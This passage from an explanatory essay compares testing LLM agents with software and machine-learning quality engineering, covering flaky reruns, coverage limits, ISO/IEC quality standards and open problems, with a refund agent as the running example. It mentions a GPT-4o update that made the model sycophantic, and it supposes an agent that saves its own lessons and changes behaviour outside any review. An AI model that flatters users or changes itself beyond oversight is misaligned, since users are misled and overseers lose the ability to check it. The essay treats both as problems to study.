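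| Repeatability: the same input gives the same result | The agent may decide the same case differently on each run | With statistics added, as many runs and a limit on the failure rate |
| Coverage: the team can count what its tests have exercised | The shop can count lines of code but not possible requests | Unchanged for code. Fails for requests, because nobody can list them |
| Modularity: a team can test and change one part without disturbing the others | One sentence in the prompt can affect every task | Unchanged for tools. Fails for the prompt and the model, which all tasks share |
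| Location of faults: a failure leads back to a piece of code | A wrong refund may come from the model, a document or a combination, with no error message | Unchanged for faults in code. Elsewhere with statistics added, by comparing or repeating runs |
| Meaning of "fixed": a failing test now passes, and will until someone changes the code | A faulty agent may pass by luck, and the model's supplier can bring the fault back | With statistics added, as a lower failure rate that the team keeps measuring |

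Much of the product is ordinary software, including the harness, the order lookup and the refund call. Software quality engineering methods apply to that code unchanged. Some of the worst faults were in this code, including the one in the shop's upload script and the Claude Code bug that kept deleting old reasoning.

Some software habits do harm when a team applies them to the agent itself. Huo and colleagues compare the agent's varying results to flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next even though the program hasn't changed. Software teams often rerun a flaky test up to three times and accept any pass. That is reasonable when the test is at fault, such as when a test server is slow, but the agent's variation is in the product itself. An agent that wrongly pays in 20% of runs will pass at least one of three tries 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³), so rerunning the test would hide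 a fault that affects one customer in five.

Closing a bug report is also less conclusive than it used to be. If a fault occurs in 6% of runs and an engineer's repair does nothing, a single run afterwards will still pass 94% of the time. It takes 49 runs to bring the chance that an ineffective repair passes all of them below 5% (0.94⁴⁹ ≈ 0.048). The bug tracker should record a failure rate and a date instead of "closed", because the rate applies only to the model and traffic of that date.

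### Lessons from earlier machine learning

Engineers who ran machine-learning products met most of these problems before language models arrived. "Technical debt" is Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the extra work that working quickly now creates later. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, draws on what they had seen at Google to argue that machine-learning products build up debt at the level of the whole system, where the usual remedies for untidy code don't fix it. It also explains that the specification is missing because developers turn to machine learning precisely when they can't express the behaviour they want in code without relying on outside data.

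Their best-known principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model that predicts clicks on advertisements combines many inputs. If the values of one input shift, training may change the weight the model gives to all the others. Changing the settings or the choice of training data can have the same effect. Improving one part of a system can therefore make the whole system worse. Suppose the shop's deciding agent is wrong in 10% of cases and its checking agent misses a fifth of those errors, so 2% of decisions are still wrong after checking. The shop then moves the deciding agent to a better model, the one the checker already uses. The deciding agent's error rate falls to 6%, but the checker now shares its blind spots and misses half the errors, so 3% of decisions are still wrong after checking.

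Sculley and colleagues thought unit tests and end-to-end tests were valuable but insufficient in a changing world, so they also wanted live monitoring with automatic responses. One of their suggestions, the action limit, needs no oracle. It caps how much a system may do before an alarm alerts a person. The shop could set one at twice the refunds of its busiest normal hour. They also mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code.

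*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) turns this kind of experience into 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals. A team with 6, 5 and 7 points but 1 for monitoring scores 1, which puts it in a band that warns of possible "serious holes in reliability". Ordinary unit tests don't count towards the score, because Breck and colleagues assumed teams would already have them.

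Of 36 teams interviewed at Google, no more than 80% used any one test on the list. One team discovered that its model's inputs came from a thousand-line file with no tests. Perhaps the most important test checks for differences between how a team computes an input for training and how the live product computes it, and this test was also among the least used. A similar mismatch probably distorted OpenAI's replay forecasts.

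For *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019) interviewed 14 people and surveyed 551 at Microsoft. They identified three differences from earlier software: data are harder to find, manage and version than code, reusing a model takes machine-learning skills, and models don't stay separate as code modules do. Data problems were the top challenge at every level of experience. Evaluating and deploying changed models ranked fifteenth for the least experienced third of respondents and fourth for the most experienced, perhaps because experienced people get the harder work. The results come from one company and rely on self-reports by its staff.

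### What changed when teams began to rent models

Amershi and colleagues gave the example that a team could not simply join a model of English to a separate model for ordering pizza. A shop can now rent a general model and give it a paragraph of instructions for taking pizza orders. The barrier to reuse has largely gone, and much of the work on training data has moved to the supplier, along with several of the 28 tests. The shop can't check whether its supplier's training is reproducible or numerically stable, though it can still run canary releases, practise rollbacks and compare quality between groups of customers.

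Entanglement also occurs in prompts, where a change that improves one task can worsen another. In Commey's experiment, generic prompt rules helped one model extract data but made it much worse at answering from documents, without any retraining.

Renting a model also makes an old dependency problem worse. Sculley and colleagues warned about relying on inputs that another team owns and may update at any time. Even an improvement can do damage, because the receiving system has adapted to the old errors. Suppose the shop's model used to write dates with the month first, so the harness swaps the two numbers. If an update makes the model write dates correctly, the harness will turn 3 April into 4 March. Sculley and colleagues suggested keeping a frozen copy of the input until someone had checked the new one. A shop can do that with a rented model only until the supplier retires the dated version.

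The oracle, meaning the way to tell whether an output is correct, is also weaker. A team that predicts clicks can measure live accuracy almost immediately because it sees whether each person clicked, but nobody tells the shop whether a refusal was right.

### Coverage

Programmers measure how thoroughly they have tested a program by counting the parts that the tests ran. If the harness has 2,000 lines and the tests run 1,800 of them, line coverage is 90%, and a tool can list the other 200. Branch coverage does the same for the outcomes of each yes-or-no decision. Full coverage doesn't prove that the program works, since a line can be right for one value and wrong for another, but the team can still see which lines no test ran.

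Line coverage reveals very little about the agent. One refund conversation may run most of the harness's lines yet give almost no evidence of how the agent would treat a different request. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ possible requests of 20 words. Even if only one in 10²⁴ made sense, 10³⁶ would remain, so any test set covers effectively none of them.

Huo and colleagues report that no accepted substitute exists. Teams choose edge cases from their knowledge of the business, sample past runs or group similar requests, and each project makes its own judgment about when to stop. The main things a team can count are these:

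| Substitute | What the shop would count | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Kinds of request that have test cases | Kinds that nobody has thought of |
| User groups | Languages, countries, new and returning customers | People who belong to several small groups at once |
| Tools | Tools the agent called, and which followed which | Correct calls based on the wrong information |
| Known failures | Past failures that have a test | Anything that goes wrong for the first time |

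The number of combinations of these grows quickly. Eight kinds of request, five languages, four order states and three tool conditions (working, slow and failing) make 480 combinations. Software testers reduce such numbers with pairwise testing, which includes every pair of values at least once and needs only 40 cases here. Those cases could still miss a fault that needs three conditions together, such as a gift, a message in Spanish and a slow order lookup.

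A single run is also not enough to count a combination as covered. Showing with 95% confidence that a combination fails less than 10% of the time takes 29 runs without a failure (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), or 1,160 runs for the 40 cases.

Tool coverage has a similar limit. Over ten steps, the agent could call its four tools in more than a million different orders, but the shop can realistically test all 16 ways one tool can follow another. The kettle refund would have counted as covered on this measure, despite the wrong policy.

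Test coverage of each user group helps catch failures that don't show up in the overall average. Breck and colleagues describe a model whose accuracy rises by 1% overall while falling by 50% in one country. They suggest release limits for each group, such as an error rate below 5% and a change of less than 1% from the previous version. Checking the second limit requires a lot of data, because distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 6% one takes about 8,200 cases per version in every group, by the sample-size formula for separate samples. This is feasible for a team with millions of logged clicks but not for one with 200 test cases.

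A statistical method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives the nearest thing to a coverage percentage for requests. The shop takes a random sample of 500 conversations, sorts them by kind of request and counts the kinds that appear exactly once. If there are 15, roughly 3% of all conversations (15/500) belong to kinds missing from the sample. This estimate depends on how finely the shop divides the kinds. It also doesn't measure harm, so the missing 3% could be trivial questions or customers in distress.

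A test set can also leave out entire qualities of a system. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered qualities such as security, speed, privacy or recovery from a failed tool, and most of those tests covered security.

### The ISO/IEC quality models

ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), the current edition of ISO/IEC 25010, lists nine qualities a team should consider for software and related products: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Each has subdivisions. Functional suitability, for example, includes functional correctness, the ability to give accurate results to the intended users.

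The companion standard for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, was first published in June 2023. ISO's *Software engineering* (2024) is its European adoption. The standard adds user controllability, functional adaptability, robustness, transparency and intervenability (how far an operator can step in to prevent harm). A separate list for quality in use covers transparency and the reduction of societal and ethical risks. The standard also redefines functional correctness because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances", as quoted in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary from a software-architecture project.

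The current AI standard came out five months before the revised software standard, so it extends the 2011 version, which did not include safety as a main characteristic. A second edition of the AI standard will correct this mismatch. CEN's *Software engineering*, the European listing for the draft, shows that voting closed in March 2026 and gives July 2027 as the publication date. The draft adds environmental sustainability and a model for AI services that includes traceability as a quality.

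These models are useful for finding gaps in a list of requirements. For example, the shop might notice that it had never decided how staff could interrupt a refund. But the models don't specify how to test a requirement such as robustness, including how many wordings to try, how often to run each one or how to allow for a grader's mistakes. Other standards in the family define measures, and the draft refers readers to a separate series, ISO/IEC 42119, for testing AI systems. Even with a complete set of measures, the shop would have to decide what failure rate to accept. Neither list mentions sycophancy, so OpenAI could have gone through every heading before the GPT-4o update and still needed someone to think of it under "societal and ethical risk".

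### Engineering problems without an accepted solution

Huo and colleagues' August 2026 paper lists three open problems. One is the lack of a coverage measure, and another is the difficulty of finding the original mistake in a run of 50 to 200 steps. The third concerns agents that learn by saving lessons or skills from past runs.

Suppose the refund agent once approves a gift refund without a receipt, the customer is pleased, and the agent saves the lesson "gifts don't need receipts". It may then apply the lesson to everyone. No developer has edited anything, so no release gate runs. Huo and colleagues ask who audits such a change, how to tell whether saved skills are getting worse before they cause harm, and when a person should step in.

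One answer is to treat every saved lesson as a release, with a version number, a test and a way to undo it. If the agent saves 50 lessons a day and the regression set takes 1,000 runs, testing each lesson separately takes 50,000 runs a day. Testing each day's lessons together takes 1,000, plus a search through the batch when the score falls. The agent would then learn a day late, which seems acceptable where money is involved.

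The tools are also incomplete. Tracing products show engineers what happened in a run, but they are usually separate from the team's test frameworks, so a check that an engineer makes by eye while debugging rarely becomes an automatic test. Huo and colleagues want frameworks that let developers write rules about a whole run, such as "never pay before reading the policy". They also want mock tools that reproduce both a real tool's results and the effect of its description on the agent's choices. Agent frameworks rarely let a team make a tool fail on purpose to see how the agent responds.

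### Is this a new discipline?

One view is that evaluations are essentially software tests. Breck and colleagues compare training a model to compiling a program, with the training data as part of the source code. They conclude that data needs tests like code, and that a trained model needs monitoring and rollback like any program. Huo and colleagues also start from established testing methods and ask what agents still lack.

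This view does not fit the GPT-4o update well. OpenAI should have written a test for sycophancy, but such a test needs a line between warmth and flattery, and no specification defines one. Reasonable users would draw it in different places, and the right place may depend on whether someone is asking about a poem or about stopping their medication. Someone has to study how people respond before there is a standard to test against.

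Others treat evaluation as scientific measurement. In a paper on error bars, Miller describes evaluations as experiments and borrows methods from other sciences. Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any measurement of a deployed system and report repeated calls for guidance on field studies. They think DevOps and MLOps tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI needs.

Measurement is a poor way to catch a fault like the Claude Code bug, because an average over all sessions would understate the damage to those that had been idle for an hour. An engineer could instead set a test clock forward by an hour, send two messages and check that the program deleted old reasoning only once. One run is enough, because the faulty code does the same thing every time.

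A third group puts more weight on direct use and feedback. Husain and Shankar tell teams to read traces before writing any graders, and Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its metrics over its testers. Maiorano cites Facebook engineers who considered their own use of a product and feedback from trial users critical to release quality. None of them rejects formal tests, and Maiorano's release gate uses staff conversations as test cases.

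Staff use is a poor test of a product when customers differ from staff. Breck and colleagues interviewed one Google team that relied heavily on its own use of a global service and had no evaluation or monitoring that would show whether predictions were poor in a single country. Customer feedback also has gaps, as the shop's late refunds showed.

Many of these methods are new only to software teams. Control charts came from factories, and the correction for a grader's errors came from medical testing. CEN's draft describes a prevailing view that AI systems need modified versions of existing verification and validation techniques, and the evidence mostly supports that view. The exceptions are coverage of open-ended requests and control over agents that change themselves, for which nobody has yet found an adequate method to modify.

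The shop can choose a method based on what it knows about a fault. If an engineer can name an input on which the faulty version always fails, an ordinary test takes the least work. If the fault only makes failures more frequent, the shop has to measure the failure rate. If nobody knows what to look for, someone who understands refunds should read conversations until they know.
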